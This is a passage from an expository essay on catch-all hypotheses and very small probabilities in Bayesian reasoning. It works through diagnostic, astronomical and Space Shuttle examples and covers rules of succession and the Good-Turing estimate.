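# Catch-all hypotheses, very small probabilities and the grouping of extreme claims

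## What are a catch-all hypothesis and a class of extreme claims?

A catch-all hypothesis is the hypothesis that none of the listed hypotheses is true. Anyone who lists the explanations that come to mind and then adds "or something else" is using one. An extreme claim is one that would matter enormously if true and that most people find very improbable when they first hear it, such as a forecast that civilisation will collapse within ten years. People usually put such a claim in a class with similar claims and judge it at least partly by how those turned out.

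Catch-all hypotheses and classes of extreme claims are both common in everyday reasoning. A doctor who sees a child with a fever during influenza season lists influenza, strep throat (a bacterial infection) and gastroenteritis (an infection of the gut) as possible causes. She also reserves some probability for a cause that is not on her list, and that remainder is a catch-all hypothesis. A newspaper reader sees a prediction that a solar storm will wreck the world's power grids before the end of the decade. He dismisses it because he remembers other forecasts of disaster whose dates passed without incident, so he is judging this claim by the record of a class of extreme claims.

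### The doctor's arithmetic

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the doctor's credences are 0.50 for influenza, 0.20 for strep throat, 0.15 for gastroenteritis and 0.15 for something else. The four entries are possible main causes of the fever, so exactly one of them is right. They form a partition, which is a division of the possibilities into cells that do not overlap and together cover everything. Credences over a partition have to add up to 1, as these do.

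The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses bets to illustrate why credences in a statement and its denial should add up to 1. Someone with credence 0.75 in a statement and 0.30 in its denial should be willing to pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the statement is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the buyer spends $105 to get $100. The doctor therefore has to take any probability she gives to "something else" from the illnesses she has named. If she dropped the catch-all and rescaled the rest, her probability for strep throat would rise from 0.20 to about 0.24, although she had learned nothing new about the child.

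Now the child complains of a sore throat. The doctor's credences before this news are her priors. To revise them, she needs a likelihood for each cell, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. She then uses Bayes' rule to calculate each new credence, or posterior, by multiplying the cell's prior by its likelihood and dividing by the sum of these products over all cells.

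| Cause of the fever | Prior | Likelihood of a sore throat | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.40 |
| Strep throat | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.48 |
| Gastroenteritis | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.04 |
| Something else | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.030 | 0.08 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.375 | 1.00 |

For strep throat, the calculation is 0.180 ÷ 0.375 = 0.48. The likelihoods need not add up to 1, because each assumes a different hypothesis. The likelihood for an unnamed illness is much less certain than the others, because nobody knows how often such an illness causes a sore throat. De Heide (2021) points out in *Bayesian learning* that even a placeholder symbol for such a number is hard to interpret. If the doctor had guessed 0.60 for this likelihood instead of 0.20, the probability of strep throat would have been 0.41.

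A prior of zero for "something else" would have been worse than a bad guess, because zero times any likelihood is zero. The doctor could then never raise that probability by Bayes' rule, however the child's symptoms developed. The catch-all also changes what she may conclude by elimination. If reliable tests rule out influenza and gastroenteritis, strep throat is the only illness left on her list, but its probability is 0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.08), or about 0.86, and the remaining 0.14 belongs to "something else". *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* makes the same point about science, where ruling out rival theories supports the remaining one only if there is no good reason to expect plausible theories that nobody has yet proposed.

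Credences matter because people act on them. The expected value of an action is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose antibiotics spare a child with strep throat one day of illness and give any other child half a day of stomach upset. At a credence of 0.48 in strep throat, the expected value of treatment is 0.48 × 1 − 0.52 × 0.5 = 0.22 days. At the earlier credence of 0.20, it is −0.20 days, so the doctor should have waited.

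The expected-value formula gives the same result for a given probability, wherever that probability came from. *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, compares winning $100 on the toss of a fair coin with winning $100 if a little-known business goes public, where the investor has guessed a 60% chance and lowered it to 50% to be cautious. Both prospects have an expected value of $50, even though long experience with coins supports the first probability and almost nothing supports the second.

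### The size of the remainder

The philosopher Abner Shimony made the catch-all part of the theory of scientific inference in 1970. In Shimony's account, a scientist spreads credence over the hypotheses that somebody has seriously proposed, and the catch-all covers everything else. Statisticians had discussed the idea before 1970. In *The Bayesian “catch-all” factor*, Barnard (2014) accepts that a "something else" entry can complete a list of possibilities if the person making the list honestly thinks that entry rather improbable. Barnard also warns that a question can contain a hidden list. For example, asking for the melting point of californium presents a list of temperatures as though it were complete.

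Medicine offers a check on Barnard's condition, because the right diagnosis often becomes known later. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, used 1,572 teaching cases that doctors and medical students had worked through online. A single person's top three diagnoses included a correct one 62.5% of the time. In the other 37.5% of cases, the correct diagnosis was "something else", outside those three. When the researchers pooled the answers of nine people into one ranked list, the top three entries missed in 14.4% of cases and the top five in 10.4%.

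*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a remainder of similar size in a different setting. Thirteen family doctors in Spain questioned simulated patients by voice and submitted up to three diagnoses for each. Working alone, they missed the right diagnosis in about 38% of consultations, after adjustment for differences between doctors and cases. When an AI assistant suggested diagnoses on screen, they missed it in about 25%.

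Neither figure would apply to routine clinic visits, because Cusacovich and colleagues chose difficult cases and teaching cases are meant to be instructive. But in hard cases "something else" is not improbable, and a doctor who reserved a probability of 0.15 for it would be reserving too little. Other doctors could name the missing illnesses. A catch-all covers both possibilities that the reasoner knows but left out and possibilities that nobody has thought of, and a colleague who looks over the list can reduce only the first kind. Philosophers use the term "awareness growth" for coming to consider a possibility one had not considered before.

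### The record of a group

A reference class is the group of cases whose record a reasoner uses to estimate the probability of a new case. The reader with the newspaper used one, as doctors do every day. *Subjectivity of pre-test probability value* describes how doctors take their prior from such a class when the data exist, for instance from how common a disease is in a population.

Fukushi, Ishibashi and Nago (2017), in *Final diagnoses and probability of new reason-for-encounter at an urban clinic*, calculated priors of this sort from four years of records at a family clinic in Tokyo. Among children who came with a fever, 6.0% turned out to have strep throat. Among those who also had a throat complaint, 25.5% did. Moving a child into this narrower group is the same calculation as using Bayes' rule to update on the throat complaint. The complaint was 5.36 times as frequent in the feverish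 children with strep throat as in those without it, so odds of 6 to 94 become about 32 to 94, which is a probability of roughly 25.5% (32 ÷ 126).

That agreement depends on the clinic having many children in both groups. The reader has no comparable data. If one in 200 of the disaster forecasts he remembers came true, his method gives the solar storm a probability of 0.5%, but he did not count them, and he chose the heading "forecasts of disaster" himself. Under "severe solar storms" he would have found a different record, including the storm of 1859 that disrupted telegraph lines. He may be right to dismiss the forecast, but he can't show that with his arithmetic until he has a reason to prefer one heading to the other.

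### Why the two belong together

Reserving a remainder and borrowing a record both replace a judgement about one hypothesis with a judgement about a class, and each is only as good as the boundary of that class. The list sets the boundary of a remainder, so adding an illness to the list shrinks the remainder. Nobody can count the remainder's members, because its only description is "not on the list". A group does have countable members, but its boundary is a description, such as "children with a fever", and whoever picks the description decides which cases to include.

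In practice people often need a group in order to size a remainder. The Tokyo doctors never found a cause for the fever in 14.7% of feverish children, 9.5% of adults under 65 and 40.1% of older patients. A doctor who wants to know how much to set aside for an unexplained fever therefore gets a fourfold range, depending on the age group she consults. (The high figure for the elderly may partly reflect treatment at home, where, the researchers suggest, doctors often treat the patient without settling on a diagnosis.)

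The physicist Richard Feynman carried out both operations for a single vehicle in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger disaster. A safety officer had counted nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer failure rate for mature designs, and that special care could bring it a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials rejected the group altogether, arguing that those rockets had carried no crew and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

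Feynman estimated how likely the Shuttle's main engines were to fail from a fault nobody had yet found. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of those failures in the second half. Engineers had apparently cured many of the faults, but Feynman still thought it reasonable to expect at least one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each mission took about 500 seconds of running, so he put the probability at 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting faults the engineers already knew about.

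The two operations usually push a strange claim in opposite directions. A catch-all leaves room for unheard-of possibilities, while a bad record counts against the particular one that somebody proposes. Suppose the doctor's 0.15 for "something else" covers 300 rare illnesses about equally. If a parent has read about one of them and is sure the child has it, the prior for that illness is 0.15 ÷ 300, or 1 in 2,000, so the doctor can doubt the parent while still taking "something else" seriously.

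### Three sizes of small probability

People use "small probability" for both 1 in 2,000 and numbers many powers of ten smaller. Three sizes of small probability need separate treatment because experience is relevant to them in very different ways.

Ordinary experience can test a probability as large as 1 in 100. Shuttle engineers put the chance of losing the vehicle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The first 24 flights returned safely, which had a probability of about 0.79 on the engineers' figure and almost 1 on the managers', so those successes only slightly favoured the managers' figure. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight, an event 1,000 times more probable on the engineers' figure. Together, the 25 flights favour the engineers' figure by nearly 800 to 1.

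A probability of one in a million can be tested only where there are millions of trials, as there are in traffic. According to the TalkOrigins Archive, a website on disputes about evolution, the French mathematician Émile Borel started from a traffic death rate of one per million in Paris and treated probabilities of that size as negligible "on a human scale". Rocket launches are too few for such a test. Feynman remarked that even the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 would mean launching a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expecting to lose one. A shorter run of flights without a failure would show only that the probability of failure was likely below one divided by the number of flights. Supporting a very low figure therefore takes a very large group of cases, and people usually get one by including cases less and less like the new case.

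Some probabilities are too small to test by experience. Borel divided one in a million by the world's population, which he rounded to a billion, and called the result, 10⁻¹⁵, negligible on a "terrestrial scale". At one trial per second, an event with that probability would happen about once in 32 million years. No record can directly support such a figure, so it has to come from an argument or a model, and any error in the argument or model carries over to the figure. Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which an implausible promise of a finite but enormous reward dominates an expected value calculation, also depends on probabilities this small.

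How can anyone give a probability to hypotheses that nobody has thought of, and do past surprises or people's own judgements help to set it? Can a figure like 10⁻¹⁵ still be trusted if the argument behind it might be mistaken, or if the claim might belong to another group? Is it ever reasonable to treat a small probability as zero when the stakes are very large?

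## How can probability be given to hypotheses nobody has thought of?

The British statistician George Barnard put this problem to Leonard Savage, one of the founders of Bayesian decision theory, in a discussion published in 1962. *G.A. Barnard*, a post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog Error Statistics, reproduces their exchange. Savage had said that probabilities, unlike likelihoods, add up to one. Barnard replied that this holds for hypotheses only if somebody can list every hypothesis that might explain the data, and he thought that nobody ever can. Once a statistician allows for a hypothesis she has not thought of, she no longer knows what to divide by to make the probabilities add up to one, and probability loses this advantage over likelihood.

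Savage answered that anyone can complete the list of hypotheses by writing "something else" at the bottom. He admitted that the probability of a particular observation given "something else" was likely to be very vague, which he called "an unpleasant reality". But he thought the probability of "something else" itself was usually very small, and he required that a person honestly find it rather improbable. Barnard objected that nobody knows the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else".

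Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian, thought Barnard's objection was a distraction. For Lindley, a posterior probability is conditional on one of the suggested hypotheses being true. Everything else can have some prior ε, and if somebody proposes a new hypothesis, statisticians add it. Barnard replied that ε might be anything up to 1 and that the "choice of letter has an emotional significance." He also doubted that such conditional probabilities were much use. Lindley said that he would bet at 2 to 1 on a conditional probability of one third, and Barnard answered that this made sense only if he knew that the condition was true. I. J. Good suggested a bet that would be cancelled if the condition was false. But Barnard wanted the odds on a hypothesis against "the rest of the universe", because those odds were the one thing that probability was supposed to provide and likelihood could not.

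De Heide points out that a Bayesian cannot start with a list of every hypothesis that might be true, either in practice or in theory. Shimony's answer was to add new hypotheses as people seriously proposed them, an idea he traced to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, and to use the catch-all to reserve probability for later ones. As Romanovskiy (2022) notes in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, without a catch-all even Einstein's general theory of relativity would have started at a credence of 0 and stayed there.

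### What the missing number does

Suppose a star has dimmed by a fifth, far more than a planet could cause. Astronomers give a credence of 0.5 to a dust cloud, 0.3 to a swarm of comets and 0.2 to something else. A year later the star dims again in exactly the same way. The probability of this repeat is 0.01 if the cause is dust and 0.001 if it is comets. To apply Bayes' rule, the astronomers also need its probability if the cause is something else, and they don't know that number. The table shows their posteriors for three guesses at it.

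| Likelihood of the repeat given something else | Dust | Comets | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.943 | 0.057 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.685 | 0.041 | 0.274 |
| 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.003 | 0.950 |

The probability of the dust cloud is about 0.94, 0.68 or 0.05, depending on the guess. In the example of the feverish child, a similar guess moved the probability of strep throat only from 0.48 to 0.41. A sore throat is fairly common in the illnesses on the doctor's list, so the unnamed illnesses made up a small part of her sum. But the repeat is improbable on both the astronomers' theories. Dust and comets together contribute only 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0053 to the sum, and "something else" is as probable as dust once its likelihood reaches 0.025. So the missing number matters most when the evidence is surprising on every listed theory, which is also when scientists have most reason to look for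 a new theory.

Savage advises keeping the prior of "something else" very small, which makes the posteriors steadier. Mayo objects that the probability of a catch-all with a low prior may take a long time to grow large enough to prompt anyone to look for new theories. If the astronomers had given the catch-all a prior of 0.001 instead of 0.2, its probability would have reached only 0.07 after the repeat, even with a likelihood of 0.5.

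Ohkubo (2021), in *Revisiting the two predominant statistical problems*, argues that the likelihood of a catch-all cannot be estimated from the known rival theories, and cites the philosopher Branden Fitelson's point that a seemingly improbable hypothesis can have a huge influence on that likelihood. The likelihood is an average over all the theories in the catch-all, weighted by their priors. Suppose one unknown theory has 1% of the catch-all's prior, or 0.002 overall, and makes the repeat certain, while all the others make it impossible. The average is then 0.01, and this one theory lowers the probability of dust from 0.94 to 0.68.

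Statisticians often avoid the problem by choosing a family of models that differ only in some parameter values, which lets them calculate the whole sum exactly. Ohkubo objects that the resulting posterior is a degree of belief in the truth of a hypothesis only if the chosen family contains the truth, and many researchers do not believe that theirs does.

### Comparing only the listed theories

Wesley Salmon, a philosopher of science, proposed in 1990 that scientists should stop trying to fill in the missing number. de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, quotes Salmon's remark that the catch-all is a hypothesis "only in a Pickwickian sense", that is, in name only. Scientists can still compare the theories they have. To compare dust with comets, the astronomers multiply the ratio of the priors by the ratio of the likelihoods:

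(0.5 ÷ 0.3) × (0.01 ÷ 0.001) ≈ 16.7

The catch-all does not appear in this calculation, and dust is about 17 times as probable as comets in every row of the table.

A ratio of this kind is enough for deciding which of two theories to work on, but not for other decisions. Suppose an observatory gains 1 from booking an instrument if the cause is dust and loses 1 if it is anything else. The expected value is about +0.9 if dust has a probability of 0.94, and about −0.9 if dust has a probability of 0.05. The ratio of 17 to 1 fits both cases. Salmon therefore in effect accepts Barnard's objection, since his proposal gives up on finding the odds of a hypothesis against all its alternatives combined. Mayo adds that a comparison can favour one hypothesis over another even when there is no good evidence for either.

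### Carving a new theory out of the remainder

A comparison also needs a rule for what happens when the list of hypotheses changes. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn supplied one in 2016, in a theory they call open-minded Bayesianism. In its "vocal" version, the catch-all's prior and likelihood appear in every calculation as symbols with no numerical value. The "silent" version drops the symbols and makes every probability conditional on the truth being on the current list. Wenmackers and Romeijn prefer a hybrid, in which the reasoner uses the silent version until somebody proposes a new theory and only then takes probability from the catch-all.

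The astronomers can show how the hybrid works. After the repeat, a colleague suggests a planet with enormous rings, which nobody had considered. If she is right, the repeat had a probability of 0.5. (Wenmackers and Romeijn would leave the catch-all's prior as a symbol, but a number makes the steps easier to follow.)

1. The astronomers go back to their credences from before the repeat. They take 0.02 out of the catch-all's 0.2 and give it to the ringed planet, which leaves a smaller catch-all of 0.18. Dust keeps its 0.5 and comets keep their 0.3.
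2. They set the smaller catch-all aside and rescale the three listed theories so that they add up to 1. Dividing each by 0.82 gives 0.610 for dust, 0.366 for comets and 0.024 for the ringed planet.
3. They multiply each of these by the likelihood of the repeat, which gives 0.0061, 0.0004 and 0.0122.
4. They divide each product by the sum of all three. Dust now has 0.33, comets 0.02 and the ringed planet 0.65.

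The probability of dust has fallen from 0.94 to 0.33, although nobody has made a new observation. Dust is still about 17 times as probable as comets, because adding the new theory reduced both probabilities by the same proportion. De Heide describes the rule as a conservative extension of ordinary Bayesian updating, which also preserves the ratios between the possibilities that the evidence doesn't rule out.

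The repeat happened before anyone thought of the rings, yet it raised their probability from 0.024 to 0.65. Scientists often count old observations in favour of a new theory, and the carve-out allows this. Some critics call it double counting, because the person who proposed the theory had already seen the evidence and may have designed the theory to fit it. The worry is serious because a close fit makes up for a very small prior. A theory that made the repeat certain would need a prior of only 0.0053 to end up with half the probability on the list.

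If a standard Bayesian has the true hypothesis on her list from the start, her predictions will almost certainly settle on the true chances as data come in. De Heide also found that none of Wenmackers and Romeijn's versions guarantees this if false theories can keep arriving forever. Suppose a coin is fair and the reasoner's list includes the hypothesis that it is fair. New theories keep arriving on which the next toss is certain to land heads, and she gives each one a probability of 0.6 when it arrives. Her probability of heads then keeps returning to 0.6 or more, so it never settles at 0.5. The guarantee holds again if the number of new theories is finite.

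To fix this, de Heide sets the likelihood of a new theory on old evidence equal to the probability that the hypotheses already on the reasoner's list gave that evidence, and limits the priors of new theories. The ringed-planet hypothesis would then stay at 0.024 until new observations supported it. This stops theories built to fit the data from gaining support from it, but it also takes away the support that other new theories seem to deserve for explaining something puzzling.

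How much probability to give the catch-all is also a problem. If it gets exactly 0.2, ten new theories at 0.02 each will use it up. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by giving it no definite value, but de Heide notes that it is then unclear whether taking 0.02 from it is too much.

### Should the old ratios always survive?

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø had proposed the ratio rule in a more general form in 2013, under the name reverse Bayesianism. When a person becomes aware of new possibilities, the ratios between her credences in the old ones should stay the same. The rule is attractive because merely thinking of a ringed planet doesn't seem to give anyone a reason to favor comets over dust.

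New possibilities often arrive with evidence, however. Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* (2021) describes a patient with a credence of 1/2 in disease A and 1/4 each in diseases B and C. His doctor then tells him that C has two variants, which he did not know, and that his tests rule one of them out. If he splits his credence in C evenly between the variants, each gets 1/8. Removing one leaves a total of 7/8, so his new credences are 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C. The ratio of A to B is still 2:1, but the ratio of A to C has risen from 2:1 to 4:1.

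Piermont keeps reverse Bayesianism for when the patient splits C, and uses ordinary updating for when the patient drops a variant. On this account, a ratio can change only when the evidence rules out part of one of the old possibilities. The account does not determine how to split C, so another patient could reasonably end up with different numbers. If the news cuts across all the old possibilities, almost any change is permissible, except that probabilities of zero must stay at zero.

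Other counterexamples involve no new evidence. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson published one in 2021, and Romanovskiy builds two more on it. For example, a shopkeeper who was 95% sure that her assistant was honest might find money missing from her till. She thinks such a shortage has a probability of 0.01 if he is honest, since he might miscount, and 0.5 if he is dishonest, so her credence that he is dishonest rises to 0.72. Then it occurs to her that the new till might record some refunds twice. Allowing for that, she raises the two probabilities to 0.2 and 0.6, and her credence that he is dishonest drops to 0.14. She has learned nothing new about the assistant or the money, but the ratio between her credences in the two old possibilities has changed by a factor of more than 15.

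A defender of the ratio rule can reply that she chose the wrong partition. If she had listed causes of the shortage (theft, miscounting and something else), she could have separated the faulty till from "something else" and kept the ratio of theft to miscounting. The reply works for this case, but it shows how much the rule depends on how a person groups the possibilities. De Canson notes that several philosophers have concluded that whether reverse Bayesianism holds depends sensitively on how one represents the growth in awareness. Romanovskiy accepts that the rule has exceptions but would still use it as part of a general procedure for revising credences.

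### The case for an ordinary probability

All these proposals treat the catch-all as defective in some way. De Canson treats it as a proposition like any other, which can have an ordinary credence. Suppose someone receives a wrapped book and can think of only two kinds it might be, a novel or a collection of poems. She has never heard of short stories. If the friend who gave it to her loves experimental literature, she has good reason to think the book is something else, even though she cannot say what. Named hypotheses can also be just as obscure as a catch-all. Someone with no training in physics who hears of two candidate theories, supersymmetry and quantum gravity, understands them no better than "neither of these".

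Anyone who has a credence in rain also has one in its not raining. Likewise, anyone who has a credence in "a novel or poems" has one in its negation, "something else". In the mathematics of probability, this catch-all is no different from any other negation. De Canson concludes that becoming aware of something means drawing a finer distinction within a possibility that was already there. When the reader of the wrapped book learns about short stories, she splits "something else" into "short stories" and "something else again", just as she might split poems into verse and prose poems.

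This is a good answer to the claim that a catch-all can never have a reasoned probability, but it helps the astronomers less. The friend's taste is evidence about how probable "something else" is, as a history of surprises in astronomy would be. Neither helps to estimate how probable the repeat is if the cause is unknown. De Canson could fairly reply that this difficulty comes in degrees and that listed theories often have unclear likelihoods too. De Canson also suggests that imprecise probabilities, which use a set of credences instead of a single one, deserve attention. If the astronomers can defend only a range of 0 to 0.05 for the missing likelihood, the probability of dust is between 0.33 and 0.94. Reporting that range is honest, but it doesn't settle whether the observatory should book the instrument.

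Romanovskiy responds to the same difficulty by arguing instead that the catch-all should have no definite prior or likelihood. He also argues that the existing arguments for always including a catch-all fail.

### Unconceived alternatives

One of de Canson's examples is a physicist who knows that scientists have abandoned many earlier theories and so expects them to abandon today's theories too. In a 2006 book, the philosopher Kyle Stanford made a different argument from the history of science. He found that scientists had repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though the evidence available to the earlier scientists supported those theories about as well as the ones they considered. He concluded that today's scientists are probably missing such alternatives to their own fundamental theories.

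Stanford's main cases come from the study of heredity. Charles Darwin thought that every part of a parent's body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. Stanford makes similar claims about Francis Galton and August Weismann, who worked on heredity after Darwin.

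The argument bears on both of the missing numbers. It suggests that the prior of the catch-all should not be tiny. It also suggests that some of the theories in the catch-all fit the present evidence well. If "something else" fitted the repeat as well as dust does, its likelihood would be 0.01 and dust would have a probability of 0.68, not 0.94. (The average could still be lower, because the catch-all also contains any number of theories that fit badly.)

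Critics have replied that scientists are less likely to overlook a good alternative now than in Darwin's time, because thousands of people work on problems that once occupied a handful, and they have better instruments and methods. Stanford has answered that peer review and competition for grants make modern scientists more cautious about radical ideas. Both effects are plausible, and it is hard to say which is larger.

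Another reply is that a new theory often keeps much of the old one. Darwin was wrong about the particles but right that parents pass some material to their offspring. Unknown theories were less of a threat to a credence in this broader claim than to a credence in the detailed mechanism. Stanford objects that scientists at the time could not tell which parts of their theories would last. Despite this objection, I find the reply the strongest, at least for claims that scientists state broadly in advance and not only after the details have failed.

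Stanford chose his cases because they illustrate the failure, so they show that it happens but not how often. To estimate how often, we would also have to count the occasions when scientists overlooked nothing important.

### Two recent models

Modellers who need a figure now have to decide how to treat hypotheses nobody has thought of. Dawid and Wells (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, include them by asking two yes-or-no questions. The first is whether low-energy supersymmetry holds, meaning that every known particle has a heavier partner at energies not far beyond those that colliders have explored. The second is whether a grand unified theory holds, meaning one that unites three of the fundamental forces at very high energies. The four possible combinations of answers cover every case, so any unknown theory falls under one of them.

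Dawid and Wells then set the missing likelihood by definition. For each of several striking observations, they add the hypothesis that some theory other than supersymmetry or grand unification explains it. The observation has a likelihood of 1 under this hypothesis, because the unknown theory is defined only as one that explains it. They then have to choose only the prior. For the observations that no other known theory explains, an optimist about physicists' ability to find the right theories gives an unknown explanation a prior of 1.25%, a neutral observer 2.5% and a pessimist 5%. The neutral figure matches the credence they give to a coherent new theory before any evidence supports it, assuming that about one such theory in 40 succeeds.

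These small percentages have large effects. The strengths of three forces seem to converge at high energies, and Dawid and Wells put the probability of this happening by coincidence at 1 in 1,000 if neither theory holds. Adding a 2.5% chance of an unknown explanation raises the probability of convergence without either theory to about 2.6%, which makes the convergence much weaker evidence for the two theories. The table gives the resulting credences in low-energy supersymmetry before and after the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, failed to find partner particles.

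| Observer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Neutral | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Pessimist | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The optimist and the neutral observer start with the same priors for supersymmetry and grand unification. They differ only in the credence they give to alternatives, and that alone separates 0.82 from 0.69. (The pessimist also starts with lower priors for the two theories.)

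Dawid and Wells think it is seldom advisable, in a field that is still progressing, to give less than 1% to the emergence of an unknown explanation. If 1% is reserved for one, an observation has a probability of about 0.01 without supersymmetry, whether the coincidence alone has a probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻¹⁶, because the reserve is much larger than either. They chose the 1% by judgement, from general experience in physics, and did not derive it from a count of past surprises.

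Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, don't include a catch-all hypothesis in their model, which weighs the evidence that AI systems and animals have subjective experience. The model contains 13 "stances", which are theories or looser views about what indicates consciousness, and it averages their results, weighted by how plausible experts find each stance. The researchers considered adding an "Unknown Theory X" but decided against it because they didn't know what prior to give it or what it would predict about the systems they were studying.

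Dawid and Wells's device would not have helped Shiller and colleagues, because it relies on a definite observation for the unknown hypothesis to explain, such as the converging forces, and nobody can directly observe whether a chicken or a chatbot is conscious. Leaving out unknown theories could change the results a great deal. Suppose the listed stances give a system an average probability of 0.10, and the unknown theory deserves 30% of the weight. The overall probability is then 0.07 plus 0.3 times the probability that the unknown theory implies, so it could be anything from 0.07 to 0.37. Shiller and colleagues acknowledge that their results reflect only current theories, and they advise caution about the absolute figures.

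They also suggest two partial substitutes. One is to use a broad stance, such as overall similarity to living things known to be conscious, as a rough guide to what the true theory requires. The other is to invent a new Theory X each time the model runs, by picking some of the model's features at random and giving them random evidential weights. This would produce a number, but every invented theory would use features already in the model, and the true theory might depend on one that nobody has included.

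## Can past surprises show how much probability to reserve?

Most people can remember being surprised by something they had never considered, and they expect it to happen again. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, defend this expectation as ordinary induction. In the standard models of games with limited awareness, a player cannot believe that there is anything she is unaware of. But a real player can recall her own earlier surprises and watch other people overlook things, and both give her grounds for thinking that she is overlooking something now.

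Past surprises are a reason to give the catch-all a probability above zero, but they don't show how far above. To get a number, a reasoner needs a count of past cases and an assumption about how the next case relates to them.

### An event that has never happened

In 1774 Pierre-Simon Laplace published what statisticians now call the rule of succession. It assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of producing some event, and that before any trials all values of this chance between 0 and 1 are equally probable. If n trials pass without the event, the probability that it happens on the next one is 1/(n + 2). This is the average of all possible chances p, each weighted by (1 − p)ⁿ, the likelihood of n trials without the event. Each such trial shifts weight towards low values of p, but the average never reaches zero.

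After 24 safe Space Shuttle flights, the rule gives a 3.8% (1 in 26) probability that the 25th will fail. That is about four times the engineers' figure and nearly 4,000 times the managers'.

If the event has already happened s times in n trials, the formula becomes (s + 1)/(n + 2), which can give a probability for a catch-all. Suppose astronomers had records of 30 stars that dimmed strangely, and 6 turned out to have a cause that nobody had listed at the time. They could then defend a prior of 7/32, or about 0.22, for "something else" in the next case.

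Under Laplace's rule, after n trials without an event, the probability that the next m trials also pass without it is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 24 safe flights, the probability that the next 25 are all safe is only one half. The rule also gives zero probability to the general law that the event never happens, however long the record. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan called a result of this kind "at variance with all our notions". He regarded the rule's probabilities for an unbroken run as minimum values, which other knowledge could raise.

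The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a remedy in 1932, which Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) reconstruct in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*. Haldane gave a prior probability of one half to the hypothesis that the event is impossible. He spread the other half evenly over the possible values of the event's chance, as Laplace had done with the whole.

1. If the event is impossible, n uneventful trials have a likelihood of 1. If it is possible, their average likelihood is 1/(n + 1). The probability that the event is possible therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/(n + 2).
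2. If it is possible, Laplace's rule gives it a probability of 1/(n + 2) on the next trial.
3. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 2)².

For the 25th Shuttle flight, this gives a probability of 1/676, or 0.15%. Wagenmakers and colleagues also correct a slip in Haldane's formula for other priors. If P is the prior probability that the event is impossible, and n trials have passed without it, the probability that it happens on the next trial is (1 − P) ÷ [(n + 2)(nP + 1)].

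| Prior that failure is impossible | Probability of failure on flight 25 |
|---|---|
| 0 (Laplace) | 3.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 (Haldane) | 0.15% |
| 0.9 | 0.017% |

Every row uses the same 24 flights. Haldane's prior makes sense for a mathematical conjecture that has held for every number checked, because there may be no exceptions. But nobody had a good reason to give a probability of one half to the hypothesis that a Shuttle could not fail.

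*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the opposite complaint about Laplace's prior. It argues that the rule typically overestimates the probability of unprecedented events, because it starts at one half on the first trial. The post recommends a lower starting value, taken from similar cases or common sense. With a starting value of 1%, a variant of Laplace's prior that Wagenmakers and colleagues describe gives 1/124, or 0.8%, after 24 safe flights. The flights barely change the estimate, so it depends mostly on the choice of starting value.

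### A kind of event that nobody has named

Laplace's and Haldane's rules apply to events that somebody can describe in advance, but a catch-all also covers kinds of event that nobody has described. Statisticians call predicting such events the sampling of species problem, after the biologist who wants to know whether the next animal she catches will belong to a species new to her. In *Predicting the unpredictable*, Zabell (1992) treats it as one instance of a major difficulty for theories of induction, which is what to do when something unsuspected turns up.

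Suppose a safety board has investigated 200 accidents and found 30 different causes. Fourteen causes occurred once, six occurred twice, and the other ten account for the remaining 174 accidents. What is the probability that the next accident will have a cause not among the 30?

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of observations, which here is 14/200, or 7%. Types seen once matter because removing one of these accidents from the record leaves no other with the same cause. This is true of 14 of the 200 accidents, so 7% of them would have surprised someone who knew only about the other 199.

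The estimate assumes that the observations are independent random draws from one fixed distribution. Even when that holds, *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's average squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n for the worst-case distribution. With 200 observations, that is a typical error of about 5.5 percentage points, which is large beside an estimate of 7%. The estimate would also be exactly zero if every observed cause had occurred at least twice, although new causes would still be possible.

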